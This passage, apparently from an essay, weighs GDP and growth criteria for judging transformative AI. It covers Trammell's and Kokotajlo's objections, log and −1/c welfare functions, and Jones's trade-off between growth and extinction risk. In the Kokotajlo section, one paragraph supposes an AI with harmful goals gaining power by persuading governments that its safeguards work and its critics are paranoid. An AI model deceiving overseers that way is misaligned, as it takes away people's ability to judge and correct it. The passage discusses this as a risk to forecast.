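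Trammell's central case for a fully automated world is growth about a million or ten million times as fast as today's. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he takes this as a sign of how quickly self-replicating machines might multiply. But he also gives a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts or human company, permanently limits GDP before the growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Including the slower cases under full automation, he is about 50 percent confident that growth will peak at no more than ten times its current rate. These are rough personal estimates, and they put his median close to the usual threshold for explosive growth.

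Trammell adds that a government could remove some of these limits by banning the good in question. If nobody could rent a beach, beaches would drop out of GDP and growth could explode again, although people would be worse off.

### The effect on each criterion

These problems affect the level criterion more. Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity when comparing countries in the same year, or the same country in different years, but argues that it is a poor guide when comparing possible futures with different technologies. A level criterion compares two such futures, one with AI and a baseline without it.

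Errors also accumulate over time. An error of one percentage point a year in measured growth changes the measured level of output by about 10 percent over the ten years of path A's jump, but by a factor of about 3 over the 119 years that path B takes to reach ten times the baseline. A level criterion with a short deadline is therefore much more reliable than one without a deadline.

An alternative measure is how many times their old income people would need, at the old prices, to be as well off as they are now. But for some new goods, no amount of income would make up for not having them. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died of an infection in 1836. A course of antibiotics, now cheap, might have saved him, but none was available then at any price.

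Yearly growth is easier to interpret because consecutive years have nearly the same goods and prices. If GDP grows by 30 percent in a year, production of the things people spend money on has risen very fast. Growth below 30 percent is much weaker evidence that no transformation has occurred. In the model in which every good becomes free, growth never reaches 30 percent, so a growth-rate criterion would miss an extraordinary improvement in technology.

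Trammell suggests choosing a measure to fit the question, such as energy use to track how quickly people consume the available resources. He thinks GDP growth may still be a reasonable guide to how fast the world feels like it's changing. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes judging AI by people's lasting ability to live well. Setting a threshold for this would first require a way to combine health, agency, relationships and much else into one measure.

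### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo raises a different objection, about timing. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks this will probably come before world output speeds up.

An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that much for a brilliant strategist. Political power can also shift faster than output. Companies need years to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with harmful goals might not need to seize power openly if it could persuade governments that its safeguards work and that its critics are paranoid.

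Kokotajlo also points to European colonization. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start to grow much faster until around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that growth was already rising before 1850. World population growth rose from 0.18 percent a year in the period before 1700 to 0.41 percent a year between 1700 and 1820. Kokotajlo conceded that GDP in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would probably speed up there first, but he thought most of his argument still applied.

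The AI researcher Paul Christiano was not convinced either. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects growth to speed up before the point of no return, because companies will be able to develop and sell AI products much faster than they could with earlier technologies. Those products could then affect the economy in the months or years before much better versions exist. The disagreement is largely about how quickly companies can put new AI to use, so data on adoption could help settle it.

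Regulation could also keep very capable AI from raising GDP. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes a world in which governments prevent very powerful AI tools from changing housing or medicine, so most people don't get rich. Measuring consumption instead of output would not solve this problem, because consumption would not rise either.

### Two ways to value a jump

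Even if statisticians could measure consumption perfectly, a tenfold rise would not necessarily make people ten times better off. Economists use a utility function to describe the welfare people get from consumption c. Two standard choices are log c and −1/c.

If welfare is log c, where c is consumption, every tenfold rise in consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Welfare measured as −1/c can never rise above zero, however much people consume, and a rise in consumption from 1 to 10 moves it from −1 to −0.1, 90 percent of the way to zero.

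| Consumption relative to the start | Gain with log c | Share of the largest possible gain with −1/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.7 | 50% |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 90% |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 99.9% |

The choice between these functions can determine whether a jump or lasting growth is better. Suppose consumption follows one of three paths. Path A jumps tenfold and then grows by 2 percent a year. Path B has lasting growth of 4 percent a year. Path C has the same jump as path A but then grows by only 0.5 percent a year, as in Jones and Tonetti's model if people always keep some tasks.

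If utility is −1/c, it falls short of its ceiling by 1/c each year. Summed over all future years, this shortfall is about 50 on the baseline path, 25 on path B, 20 on path C and 8 on path A. Both jumps (A and C) are therefore better than lasting 4 percent growth (B), even though the sum gives the distant future as much weight as the present. By the time path B overtakes the others, people are so rich that more consumption adds little utility. If people cared less about the distant future, the jumps would compare even better.

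With log c, path B is better than path A if people discount future welfare by less than about 0.9 percent a year, and better than path C if they discount it by less than about 1.5 percent. At discount rates below about 0.6 percent, path C is worse than having no AI, because the no-AI baseline overtakes it around year 165 and stays ahead.

These comparisons assume that everyone gets the same share of the gains. Suppose instead that average consumption rises tenfold but a tenth of the population receives the entire increase. With −1/c, average welfare rises by about 10 percent of the largest possible gain, compared with 90 percent if everyone shared equally. With log c, the gain is about a fifth of what it would be under equal sharing. The distribution of the extra consumption can therefore affect welfare more than another tenfold rise in average consumption would.

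### Growth against the risk of extinction

The same two functions imply very different limits on how much danger is worth accepting for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) considers AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for every year it runs, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption, the 10 percent gain divided by the 1 percent risk. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption.

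With log c, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises by 1 whenever log c does. For that value to rise from 6 to 10, the limit at which it is best to stop running the AI, consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. This takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With −1/c, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher. This takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the limit falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so it is best not to run the AI at all under either function.

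Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting. With the utility function −1/c, the limit is 4.9 percent for permanent growth of 10 percent a year and only 7.1 percent for immediate, infinite consumption. With a function very close to log c, the limits are 35 and 93 percent. He finds the logarithmic result unappealing because with exactly log c, any chance of survival, however small, would justify gambling on infinite consumption.

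Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher consumption does. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk with −1/c utility and 10 percent growth would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Growth rates and consumption levels could both miss this benefit. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) also found that the value of life may rise faster than consumption as people get richer, which would lead them to choose safety over faster growth.

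A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected that the cautious result largely follows from the assumptions. If extremely good futures are worth little more than fairly good ones, people will take few risks to reach them. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the comparison of paths A, B and C, because anyone who uses −1/c has already assumed that most of the benefit comes early.

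### New goods and the limit on welfare

The function −1/c may also underestimate the value of lasting growth because it leaves out new kinds of goods. Nobody benefits much from a thousandth apple in a day, but a new medicine can provide something that no quantity of apples could. If growth keeps producing such goods, the ceiling on welfare rises, and a jump followed by slow progress loses more welfare relative to lasting growth than the calculation suggests.

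Trammell and Jones try to measure this effect using the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. People pay more to stay alive if the rest of their life is worth more to them, or if they value money less. Interest rates provide an estimate of how quickly the value of money changes, which leads to the formula

growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

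For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the figures are 6.0 + 1.0 − 4.7, or 2.3 percent a year, which raises welfare almost sevenfold over the period. In their summary, Trammell and Jones put the increase at more than fivefold, compared with about a doubling when they apply a standard utility function to consumption. This evidence suggests that new and better goods account for much of the gain.

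But the estimate is fragile. It implies that lifetime welfare has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980, which is hard to believe. If the correct interest rate were 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, welfare would have fallen by more than half since 1940. With so much uncertainty about the past, nobody could yet use this method to decide whether AI had raised welfare by a set multiple.
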